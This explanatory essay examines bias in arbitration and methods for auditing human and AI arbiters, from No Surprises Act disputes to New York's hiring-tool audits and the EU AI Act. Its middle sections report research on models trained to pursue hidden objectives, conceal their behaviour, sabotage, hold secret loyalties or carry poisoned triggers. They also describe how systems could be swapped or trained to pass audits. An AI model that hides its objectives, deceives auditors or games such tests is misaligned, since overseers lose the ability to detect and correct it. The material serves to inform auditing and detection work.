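In arbitration under the No Surprises Act, the parties may be able to steer a dispute to a firm that favours them. Either party can propose or veto a firm, and the government picks one at random only if they don't agree. Watts and Hoadley, in *No Surprises Act Arbitrators Vary Significantly In Their Decision Making Patterns*, found that providers' share of wins ranged from 19 to 99 per cent, depending on the firm and the year. The firm with the most cases begun in early 2024 sided with providers more than 90 per cent of the time,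 while the firm with the fewest did so about a third of the time.

That spread is enormous, but the disputes were not randomly assigned to firms. Parties who know the firms' records may send different kinds of dispute to different firms. Watts and Hoadley also had to identify each firm from its fee, because the public files did not name it. They could do so for only 42 per cent of the single-claim disputes begun in 2024.

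Chartock and Whaley found two firms that had also worked under an earlier New York law, which told arbiters to consider a benchmark based on what doctors charge. Under the federal law, the two firms chose the provider 96 per cent of the time in more than 43,000 disputes. Working in New York may have made them used to high payments, but the comparison has the same weakness, since the disputes were not randomly assigned to them.

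### Weak offers and selective filing

An impartial arbiter could also side with providers most of the time if insurers made poor offers. In the standard economic model, the arbiter decides what payment would be fair and picks the offer closer to it. Suppose the arbiter thinks $300 is fair and the provider asks for $500. The insurer wins if it offers $200, which is $100 from the fair payment, while the provider's offer is $200 away. If the insurer offers only $50, it is $250 away, so the provider gets its $500.

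Under the model, each side should win about half the time, because a party that keeps losing should make a more moderate offer. Insurers don't seem to have done so. In disputes between UnitedHealthcare and the staffing company TeamHealth, the most frequent opponents in the data, Chartock and Whaley found that the insurer's offers clustered at zero or at the benchmark. They suspect that insurers are protesting how the law works. Becker's ASC's *No Surprises Act under attack by payers* reports that a federal judge, Thomas Thrash, wrote that it was "highly plausible to infer" that Elevance consistently makes lowball offers to raise its profits. Elevance plans to appeal.

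The typical provider in Chartock and Whaley's sample asked for about three times the benchmark. If the insurer offered the benchmark, any arbiter who thought slightly more than twice the benchmark was fair would side with the provider. Providers could therefore win 84 per cent of the time without arbiters being extremely generous.

Awards in some specialties are harder to explain this way. *New data, same problem* (Mansell, 2026) reports that awards in surgery and neurology are typically 15 to 25 times the benchmark. A provider that asks for 15 times the benchmark can beat an offer at the benchmark only if the arbiter thinks a fair price is more than eight times the benchmark. Either arbiters are very generous in these disputes, or they believe the benchmark badly understates what the services are worth. Bloomberg Law's *Employers, Insurers Call for Agency Help on Surprise Bill Arbitration*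 (2026) reports that providers accuse insurers of misleading arbiters about key payment figures.

Providers also decide which bills to dispute. In the fee schedule Watts and Hoadley describe, each side pays $115 that it can't recover, and the loser also pays the arbiter's fee. If that fee is $400, a provider with an even chance of winning breaks even only if a win would bring in $630. A provider with an 85 per cent chance needs only about $206. Providers therefore have reason to dispute the bills with the largest gaps and the best evidence, and specialists are well placed to find them. Three organisations, HaloMD, Team Health and SCP Health, filed about 38 per cent of disputes in late 2025. By contrast, the hospital chain HCA, which does mostly other business, won only about half of its cases in Chartock and Whaley's data.

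HCA's record suggests that which cases a provider files, or how well it argues them, matters a great deal. Officials also told Chartock and Whaley that providers submit far more paperwork than insurers do. But selective filing doesn't explain why insurers let so many losing cases reach a decision, since an insurer that expects to lose can save the fees by settling.

Insurers also complain that many disputes should not have reached an arbiter. CMS says arbiters found 19 per cent ineligible in late 2025, while AHIP (2025), the insurers' trade association, puts the share for 2024 at up to 39 per cent. AHIP has an interest in a high figure, but arbiters have a reason to accept doubtful disputes, because they earn their fee only if they find a dispute eligible.

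All three explanations are probably partly true. The very high awards in a few specialties are better evidence of generous arbiters than the overall win rate is, but neither shows how much of the providers' success is unjustified.

### Data that would separate the explanations

| Explanation | Comparison needed | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Arbiters favour providers | Similar disputes that a lottery sent to different firms | Providers win far more often before some firms than others |
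| Insurers make weak offers | Similar disputes in which insurers offered different amounts | Insurers that offer more win much more often |
| Providers file selectively | Disputed bills and similar bills that nobody disputed | Insurers had paid unusually little on the disputed bills |

The public files now provide some of this. From the third quarter of 2025 they name the arbitration firm, so researchers no longer have to guess it from the fee. Atta notes that they also include the insurer's initial payment and the patient's share. An auditor would still need to know which firms the government picked at random, and to have records of the bills that never reached arbitration.

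Independent reviewers should also decide a random sample of disputes again, in case every firm shares a lean. Removing names wouldn't fully hide who made each offer, because the lower one is almost always the insurer's. Awards can't be checked against later outcomes, because no later event shows what a fair price was. The closest substitute is the price that insurers negotiate with doctors in their networks. Chartock and Whaley found that only 4 per cent of those prices for a common emergency visit were above the lowest quarter of awards, but doctors may accept less from a network because it brings them patients. Reversal rates are also of little use, since judges in California and Texas have dismissed insurers' lawsuits on the ground that courts can review these awards only in limited circumstances.

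Regulators and politicians have acted without waiting for better evidence. On 4 November 2026 the government refused to recertify two of the 17 arbitration firms, according to CPR's *Feds Drop a Pair of No Surprises Arbitrators*. Parduhn (2026), in *CMS ousts 2 No Surprises arbiters as critics question impartiality*, reports that insurers welcomed the decision and that both firms said they could appeal. In October, Representative Frank Pallone, who co-wrote the Act, introduced a bill to replace arbitration from 2028 with a set rate based on in-network prices. Removing generous arbiters should lower awards if the arbiters are the main cause, but it will do much less if insurers keep making offers that a fair arbiter would reject. Insurers could test this by raising their offers in a random half of similar disputes and comparing how often they win in each half.

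## Inspecting logs, training data and model internals

Paired tests and statistics on past decisions can show that an arbiter favours one side, but they rarely show why. The remedy depends on the cause. An operator can correct a threshold in minutes, but a bias learned from old awards may require retraining. To find the cause, an auditor usually has to look inside the system.

### What each level of access adds

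| Access | Cause it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | A reaction to a feature the auditor thought to change, such as a party's name | Why the system reacts |
| Decision logs and version history | An update after which verdicts shifted | A lean present from the start |
| Prompts and configuration | A low threshold for denial, or instructions that contain one party's opinion | Anything the model learned in training |
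| Training data | Past awards that favoured one role, or planted examples | Whether the model learned from them |
| Model weights | A hidden objective, or an internal reaction to an irrelevant cue | Who put it there, and whether they meant to |

Suppose an insurer's software refuses too many valid claims. If the log records the software's estimate of the chance that each claim is invalid, the auditor can sort the claims by that estimate. If the software paid every claim below 0.09 and refused every claim above it, she has found the threshold without seeing the configuration. The configuration would confirm the figure, and its change history could show who set the threshold and when. If the threshold is instead a reasonable 0.5, but the estimates are too high for one kind of patient, the fault is in the model and she needs the training data.

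Suppose the system was trained on 1,500 past awards in construction disputes. Independent reviewers could decide a random 200 of those disputes again. If they gave contractors less in 40 cases and more in 10, McNemar's statistic would be 18, and an imbalance that large would rarely arise by chance. By the reviewers' standard, the old awards would favour contractors. To find out whether the system learned this bias, the developer could retrain it on corrected awards and compare the two versions on the same disputes.

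### Anthropic's hidden-objective exercise

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an experiment on how much different kinds of access help auditors. One group of researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four teams who did not know the objective tried to find it.

The objective was to get high scores from the reward models that rate a language model's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 flaws that reward models might have, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that described these flaws as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, along with new flaws that the researchers introduced during testing. This is good evidence that it had learned a general objective and not just 47 separate habits. The researchers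 also trained it never to admit the reason for its behaviour.

Each team began with an open-ended investigation. The researchers then revealed one of the 52 behaviours and asked the team to explain its cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause. Three of the four teams succeeded.

The teams chatted with the model and recorded its odd behaviour. When they asked it to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the start of its reply as if it were making private notes, and it sometimes continued by revealing that it was avoiding any mention of reward models. The breakthrough came when teams found the few training documents that described the flaws, because they could then read the list of flaws or ask the model for it.

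The best-performing team found those documents after 90 minutes of work by one researcher. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They traced the documents through a feature that responded to text about flaws in reward models. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text about AI models with concerning behaviour worked equally well.

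The internal tool did better when the auditor started from a symptom, such as an omelette recipe with chocolate in it. Searching the data for such a recipe only turned up more recipes. But features for reward-model flaws were active while the model wrote one, and the researchers showed, by switching those features on and off, that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. Anthropic describes that access as crucial in the exercise but warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. It also notes that real training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains everything. If a system had learned from 1,500 awards to favour contractors, the evidence would be spread across many of those awards.

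### Automated auditing agents

Human teams are expensive and can't repeat an investigation once they know the answer, so researchers have built auditing agents, which are language models that question another model, use tools on it and report what they find. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported in July 2025 that one such agent found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models.

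Later tests with models trained to hide their behaviour gave lower success rates. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of its attempts. This rose to 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which used another language model to write many fragments of text for the target model to continue outside its usual chat format. The average success rate across all tools was 22.2 per cent on the hardest group of models, which the researchers had trained on example conversations and then penalised for admitting their behaviour.

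The scoring behind those figures was lenient in one respect, because the agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. An auditor who reported ten different leans in an arbiter, nine of which didn't exist, would have little credibility. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better.

Tools that read or altered the models' internal activity did worse than the best tools that did not. One that pushed models towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3 per cent, partly because the models then produced false confessions and the agent followed them up. Auditors may still need more than a chat window, because continuing raw text requires a kind of access that many commercial services do not offer.

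Concealment seems to make a large difference to whether an audit catches a sabotaging model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and accused neither of the two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

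Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, tested an agent on 163 models with planted medical biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. The agent did better when a model's written reasoning mentioned the bias. Tools for inspecting model internals helped it find the racial bias, but the honesty tool made it worse at finding a bias about age. The training method also affected how much the tools revealed. Success rates on planted biases are therefore only a rough guide to how well an agent would find a bias that arose on its own.

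### Recovering a hidden decision rule

An auditor who suspects a particular decision rule could ask the model for its reasons. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested when this works, using 720 small models trained to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of those pieces. An auditing program was given ten decisions and had to predict others.

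Reading the models' explanations raised the program's accuracy from 73.0 to 81.8 per cent when the researchers had trained the models to explain themselves honestly, but lowered it from 75.0 to 73.1 per cent when they had trained the models to give false explanations. The best internal tool, which estimates how much each piece of information contributed to the decision, raised accuracy to about 79 per cent whether the explanations were false or missing. Most other internal tools added little. When the rules used four pieces of information, every method was right only about 57 to 61 per cent of the time, not much better than guessing.

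Zhong and colleagues found that the weaker tools mostly showed which information a model represented, not which information decided the outcome. Such a tool might show that a claims model represented the hospital's name, but not whether the name affected the decision. Changing the name and rerunning the claim would test that more directly.

### Traces of bias in a judge's internal activity

In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (July 2026), Xu, Li and colleagues looked for signs of bias inside model judges while the judges scored answers from 1 to 10. At each layer of processing, a language model represents the text as a list of thousands of numbers. We can treat this list as a point in space, and a *direction* is a way of moving that point.

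Suppose a layer produced only two numbers. A plain answer might produce (3, 1), and the same answer with an irrelevant cue added might produce (3, 4). If adding the cue to another answer changed its numbers from (5, 2) to (5, 5), the cue would have raised the second number by 3 both times, and the direction associated with the cue would be (0, 1).

The researchers made such pairs from 4,500 answers using seven kinds of cue, including false claims about who wrote the answer and what other reviewers thought. A note that most reviewers disliked an answer lowered the average score given by one judge, Llama-3.1-8B, from 5.84 to 4.28. To find a direction, they selected pairs in which the cue had clearly changed the score, then summarised the differences in internal activity.

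They then tested whether the direction affected scores or merely accompanied the bias. If *h* is the activity in a layer and *v* is the direction, they replaced *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*,

where α sets the size and sign of the change. Adding the direction while the judge read a plain answer lowered the score, as the cue had done. Subtracting it while the judge read an answer with the cue brought the score back close to its original level. Random directions of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect, so the result did not come from disturbing the model in just any way.

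The same measurements can flag suspect verdicts. The researchers used them to predict whether a cue would lower the score by at least one point, on three sets of questions kept out of training. Their detector had an AUC of 0.82, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen biased verdict above a randomly chosen fair one. A language model given only the text scored 0.63, and guessing would score 0.5.

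A detector with an AUC of 0.82 is useful for choosing which files to review, but its flags do not prove bias in any one case. If its scores follow normal distributions, it can catch about half the biased verdicts while wrongly flagging a tenth of the fair ones. Among 10,000 verdicts of which 500 are biased, it would flag about 250 biased verdicts and 950 fair ones.

The study has not shown that the method can detect favour towards a party in a real dispute. The judges scored answers to test questions, and the researchers already knew which cues to look for. They examined the internal activity of only three open-weight models, all much smaller than the leading ones. They do not claim that a cue affects the score only through the direction. An auditor could apply the method to case files with the parties' names swapped, but she would first need to run paired tests to find verdicts that changed.

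### Training data and records of provenance

Tests from outside have rarely found secret loyalties unless the auditor already knew whom the model favoured. Lamerton and Roger (2026) confirmed this in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, using models they had trained themselves. Inspecting the training data can work even if the auditor doesn't know whom the model favours. Lamerton and Roger mixed the conversations that taught the loyalty into ordinary ones, then had a language model rate each conversation in random samples of 100 for signs of concern. Five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were planted when one in eight of all conversations was, compared with one of three when the share was one in 32.

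These counts are tiny, and the monitor gave its top rating to fewer than half of the planted conversations expected in a sample. Still, one suspicious document can be enough to start an investigation. The planted conversations stood out because they encouraged extreme and harmful acts. It would be much harder to spot an award in which the decision-maker accepted an invoice with little supporting detail from a favoured builder.

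Reviewers could read all 1,500 construction awards, but not the trillions of words used to train a general-purpose model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of various sizes. If a collection of a million documents contained those 250, a random sample of 1,000 would have only a 22 per cent chance of including any of them. Some methods disguise the planted data so well that filters miss it even when the defender knows what the attack is meant to do.

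Provenance records document how a model was made. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers record the source and date of their data, which model wrote any artificial examples, every filter or edit, and who approved each release. An auditor could use these records to trace a lean to a particular change and ask the people responsible about it. Auditors need this kind of evidence to distinguish capture from an accident.

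Developers should also keep signed copies of the model from different stages of training, each with a hash, which is a short code computed from the file. Changing the file changes the hash, so an auditor can check that the model deciding live cases is the one she examined. The same check should cover the model's instructions, since changing them can change verdicts even when the weights stay the same.

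A matching hash proves that two models are identical, but doesn't show whether either is impartial. Monitoring training this way is also hard, because the weights change constantly and recording every step in full would take an enormous amount of storage. If a company's leaders ordered the bias, they might be able to falsify the records, unless someone outside the company received copies when the records were made.

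### Owners' objections and inspection on their premises

Owners often have legitimate reasons to refuse access. A vendor's prompts and training methods may be trade secrets. Anyone who copies the weights has most of the product, and the owner can't take the copy back. Banerjee and Aarne add that attackers who learn how a developer filters its training data can write material that gets past the filters. Case files may also contain medical or financial details about people who never agreed to an audit.

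These objections are weaker for some kinds of access than for others. A threshold is a single number, so disclosing it reveals little about how the software estimates whether a claim is valid, although publishing it might help people game the system. An auditor can start with the logs and configuration. If they do not explain why the system favours one side, the auditor can then ask for the weights.

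Inspection on the owner's premises reduces the risk of theft because the weights and case files never leave the building. The auditor brings her own test cases, runs them on the owner's computers and leaves with agreed results, such as counts and error rates. In American patent litigation, experts often inspect a company's source code under similar conditions, on a computer with no network connection. Alternatively, the owner can let the auditor run approved tools on the model remotely without downloading it.

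To protect privacy, the owner can replace names in the files with codes. The owner needs to use the same code for each company throughout, or the auditor won't be able to tell which company the system favours. Removing names may not be enough to hide the identity of a patient with a rare illness, so the most sensitive files may still have to stay on the owner's premises.

The owner still controls the computer during an on-site inspection, so a dishonest one could load a less biased version of the model for the visit. Comparing the inspected model's hash with one taken from the live service would expose the switch, provided the owner did not produce both hashes. The owner could also record the auditor's test cases and train the system to pass them next time, so the auditor should use new cases at each inspection and submit some unannounced through the ordinary service.

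## Keeping auditors independent and correcting a lean

Surprise inspections and fresh test cases work only if the auditor wants to find bias. An auditor is also an arbiter, because she decides between an owner who wants a clean report and the people whose cases the system handles. If the owner chooses and pays her, she has the same reason to please the owner that arbitrators have to please brokerage firms.

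### The Gujarat audit experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether auditors report more truthfully when the firms they audit no longer choose and pay them. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants had needed a yearly audit since 1996, with three visits to measure emissions. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But each plant hired its own auditor and paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

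The experiment ran for two years, 2009 and 2010, and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen 233 of them, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- they assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- they paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund;
- they sent engineering colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random fifth of the auditor's readings;
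- in the second year, they tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the repeats, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges took repeat readings at some of those plants as well. Auditors there had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the limit for airborne particles, but 59 per cent of the repeat readings were above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the repeats.

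The new system cut false reports by about 80 per cent, to roughly one reading in 20. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new system. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator usually saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

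Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but they did not randomise the timing. Two years is also too short to learn whether the colleges would eventually collude with auditors. They estimated the cost at about $1,300 per plant and, more tentatively, the benefits at $7,300. In January 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment and repeat checks, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study.

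### What carries over to software

Random assignment and central pay carry over most easily. A regulator could charge every vendor a levy and use it to pay auditors drawn at random from a roster. Learning a complicated system takes time, so each assignment might have to last several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest the same for financial auditors, who must first learn a client's books.

Repeat checks are in some ways easier with software, because a second auditor can run the same cases through the same stored version of a model, whereas a factory's emissions change between visits. But emissions can be checked against a numerical limit, while identifying a lean often requires judging who deserved to win. A second auditor can confirm how many verdicts changed when the names were changed, but she may honestly disagree with the first about the merits of a contract dispute.

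Paying auditors for accuracy requires test cases with known answers. The regulator could give auditors some systems with a deliberately planted lean, as Anthropic did when it trained a model with a hidden objective, and some that it has found to be fair. Without the fair systems, an auditor could get a perfect score by reporting a lean in every system.

The threat of a repeat check also has to outweigh the reward for a false report. If a clean report brings an auditor future business worth *G*, a repeat check exposes a false one with probability *q*, and exposure costs her *F*, honesty pays when

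*qF* > *G*.

If *q* is one fifth, an auditor who could gain $20,000 must stand to lose more than $100,000. Random assignment makes the check more effective because the owner can no longer reward the auditor with next year's contract, which reduces *G*.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) requires employers to have certain hiring and promotion software audited every year and to publish a summary. It took effect in practice in July 2023. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

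impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group.

If a tool advances 40 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.8. American regulators commonly treat a lower ratio as a warning sign, but the law sets no minimum.

The auditor must not have helped to build, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, she must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the employer still hires her, much as the plants in Gujarat hired theirs. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits published up to November 2024. Nearly all the employers and vendors with reports for two years used the same auditor both times. One auditor gave tools a pass or fail on various standards, and the researchers found no published fail. The tools may have deserved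 to pass, but the auditors have the same incentive that corrupted Gujarat's audits.

Some of the audits also contained little real measurement. The law allows test data when an employer has too few past applicants. At least one audit used randomly generated applicant scores, so it could not have measured anything about the tool.

A more common problem, found in 83 per cent of the audits, was that the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose a tool selected 45 of 100 women and half of the men, which gives women a ratio of 0.9. If another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and all of them were women, the true selection rate for women could be anywhere from 45/150 to 95/150, and the ratio from 0.6 to 1.27. When Gerchick and colleagues made this extreme assumption for each group in turn, 70 per cent of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28 per cent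 when they assumed that applicants with missing information had the same mix of race and sex as the others.

Few employers publish an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test. They also have a reason not to publish an audit, since it could help someone sue them for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 a day.

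The city's own checks were weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies. The city's consumer and worker protection department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same set. Three quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about the law never reached the department. The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a new commissioner, more staff and a data analysis division.

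Even a perfect audit under this law would detect only differences between demographic groups. A hiring tool that preferred résumés written by its own language model would have an impact ratio of 1 for both sexes if men and women used that model equally often. Applying the ratio to the parties in a dispute would not work either, because one side may deserve to win more often. If a company deserves to win 80 per cent of its disputes, a fair arbiter gives its opponents a ratio of 20/80, or 0.25. A law against favouring one party would have to require paired tests or independent review of a sample of decisions.

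### The EU's rules for courts and dispute resolution

The EU's AI Act classes software as high-risk if it helps judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Migliorini and Ilhão Moreira (2025) explain in *Clashing Frameworks* that the Act treats similar tools in private dispute resolution the same way when the outcome has legal effects for the parties, as in binding arbitration.

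The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* includes software that drafts decisions in small claims among its examples of high-risk systems. It excludes software that transcribes hearings or assigns cases to judges by workload and specialisation from that category. Excluding case assignment leaves a gap, because a party can benefit from being assigned a friendlier judge even if no judge uses software to decide cases.

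Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their data for bias, document the systems, make them keep logs and design them to allow human oversight. Organisations that use the systems must assign competent people to oversee them. The EU has postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The Act does not require an outside auditor for systems in this category. The provider assesses its own compliance, which is less independent than Gujarat's old system, where plants at least had to hire someone else.

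In principle, the Act could cover favouritism between parties, because its data rules apply to biases that may harm fundamental rights as well as those that lead to unlawful discrimination, and EU law treats a fair trial as a fundamental right. But the Act doesn't prescribe a test for such a lean, and a provider might check only for demographic bias. The logs may be more useful, because they would give auditors the records they need for statistical tests. A private insurer's claims software may fall outside these rules, since the Act's entry on life and health insurance covers risk assessment and pricing but does not mention claims.

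Migliorini and Ilhão Moreira want the EU to exempt commercial arbitration from some or all of the high-risk rules. They argue that rigid duties fit badly with a procedure that the parties design themselves, and that confidentiality makes the rules hard to enforce. Their case is strongest when two large companies with good lawyers choose the software together, and much weaker when one side wrote the arbitration clause. Confidentiality is also a reason for more checks, since outsiders can't analyse awards they never see.

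### Proposals for auditing AI developers

Other proposals would send independent auditors to the companies that build the models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, wants outside experts to examine leading developers' safety and security practices. Its paper *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) grades audits by how much assurance they give, from limited outside testing to a level that could support an international treaty. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji and colleagues drew on auditing in fields such as finance and health to argue that audits will not hold developers to account unless the institutions around them are carefully designed. A California bill introduced in 2025, SB 813, proposed that the state license private bodies to certify AI models, with some legal protection for certified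 developers. If developers could choose their certifier, certifiers would have a reason to compete for their business by being lenient.

These proposals mainly address dangerous capabilities, weak security and other broad harms. An auditor looking for those might find a secret loyalty, but would have no particular reason to test whether a model favours insurers over patients. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive of audits, and tests that cover more protected groups. These changes would improve laws like New York's but would not extend them to the parties in a dispute. Dillingham and colleagues' proposal for an evaluator outside the executive branch comes closer to covering such cases, because the evaluator would look for favour towards a particular beneficiary.

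### Whether human sign-off helps

Many operators rely on a person to approve each decision. WISeR requires a clinician to confirm every denial, and a human arbitrator signs the AI Arbitrator's awards. This check is of little use if the person approves everything. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had signed off more than 300,000 denials in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after software flagged the claims. That is not enough time to read a medical file, but Cigna disputed ProPublica's account and said the system sped up payment for routine tests. In Poland, where software sorted unemployed people into groups that determined what help they could get, clerks overruled fewer than one result in 100, according to the research organisation AlgorithmWatch, though such a low rate could mean that the software was usually right.

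People do catch some mistakes. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screened calls to an American child-protection hotline with the help of a risk score. A technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about each call, which a reviewer who sees only the machine's summary would lack.

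Reviewers may also correct errors more often for one side. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright examined a Kentucky policy that recommended release without money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Among moderate-risk defendants, judges overruled the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. This is evidence of racial disparity, but no published study seems to have measured whether reviewers overrule a machine equally often for insurers and patients.

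Uneven review can make a fair system unfair. Suppose software makes 100 errors against patients and 100 against an insurer, and the insurer's employee corrects 10 of the errors against patients and 40 of those against the insurer. That leaves 90 errors against patients and 60 against the insurer. Penalties for overruling the software can have the same effect. Britain's visa officials, for example, had to justify approving an application that the streaming tool had rated red. A rule requiring review only of denials favours patients, because the reviewer never sees the wrongful approvals.

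An operator can measure this by slipping drafts with known mistakes into the reviewers' ordinary work. Suppose reviewers catch 60 of 100 mistakes that hurt the insurer and 40 of 100 that hurt patients. If they were equally good at catching both kinds, a gap that large would occur by chance in only about one in 200 tests. The main drawback is the time this takes reviewers, and someone must remove the false drafts before they reach the parties.

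### What happens when arbiters know they are watched

Monitoring can change human arbiters' decisions even if nobody overrules them. In baseball, the umpire judges each pitch that the batter doesn't swing at, and calling it a strike helps the pitcher. In *Strike Three*, Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues (2011) found that umpires called slightly more strikes for pitchers of their own race or ethnicity. The difference appeared mainly where umpires faced little scrutiny, such as in ballparks without the cameras that the league used to check their calls. Umpires move between ballparks, so this pattern is unlikely to be due to different umpires working in different ballparks.

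Publicity may also correct a lean. In *Racial Discrimination Among NBA Referees* (2010), Price and Wolfers found that basketball players received more fouls when the referees were of a different race. The press covered the study widely in May 2007, before it was formally published. In *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (2018), Pope, Price and Wolfers reported that the bias had continued until the coverage and then disappeared. They think the most likely explanation is that individual referees changed how they made decisions. But this was a single event in one league, so something else may have changed at the same time.

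Both sports studies measured racial bias. In basketball, the bias was large enough to affect which team won, so it also favoured one side over the other. But neither study shows that monitoring would stop an arbitrator from favouring the firms that appoint her, and she has a financial motive that the referees lacked. With software, publicity cannot change the decisions of a fixed model directly, so it has to influence the people who can retrain or replace the model.

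### Matching remedies to causes

If a model learned its lean from old rulings, the operator has to retrain or replace the model. Other causes lie in how people choose, pay and challenge the arbiter, and correcting those requires changing the institution.

Random appointment suits cases where the lean arises because one party knows which arbiters to choose. However, it may assign an arbiter without the right expertise, such as sending a dispute about bridge foundations to someone who usually handles kitchens. Separate rosters for each speciality would reduce that problem, but small rosters make it easier to guess who will decide. If arbiters favour whoever appointed them, blind appointment can counter the lean while still letting the parties choose, though it can't stop a party from picking a known sympathiser.

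When reviewers earn more from denials, the remedy is to pay them the same whatever they decide. A flat fee removes the reward for wrongful denials, but it also removes the reward for finding invalid claims and encourages reviewers to hurry. The payer therefore has to fund quality checks, as the researchers did in Gujarat. The payer also has to cover reviews that save nothing, a cost that WISeR's formula leaves with the vendor.

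When appeals come mostly from one party, the other needs a cheaper way to have decisions reviewed. The simplest is to review every decision against that party automatically. If an insurer's software refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and a review costs $200 and corrects 80 per cent of the errors, the insurer spends $200,000 to correct 80 decisions, or $2,500 each. That makes sense for a $20,000 implant but not for a $300 test, where reviewing a random sample would be better value.

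Publishing decisions helps when only one side knows an arbiter's record. Brokerage firms already keep private rankings of arbiters, so customers would gain more from publication. The parties lose some privacy, even if the operator removes their names. Publication also helps large companies learn what a machine arbiter rewards. An operator can limit this by releasing decisions in batches after a delay, but the delay also makes it harder for outsiders to spot a new lean.

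The right to a different arbiter protects a party who suspects a lean but can't prove it. New York's hiring law offers only a weak version. Applicants can ask for another selection process, but the city's rules do not oblige employers to provide one. If the right were enforceable and a fifth of losing parties asked for a new hearing, the caseload would grow by a fifth and winners would wait longer for their money. A company with many disputes would also know better than its opponents when a second hearing was worth requesting. Allowing only one request, made before the first decision, and choosing the replacement at random would limit both problems. The replacement must not run the same language model, because it would probably repeat the first arbiter's mistakes.
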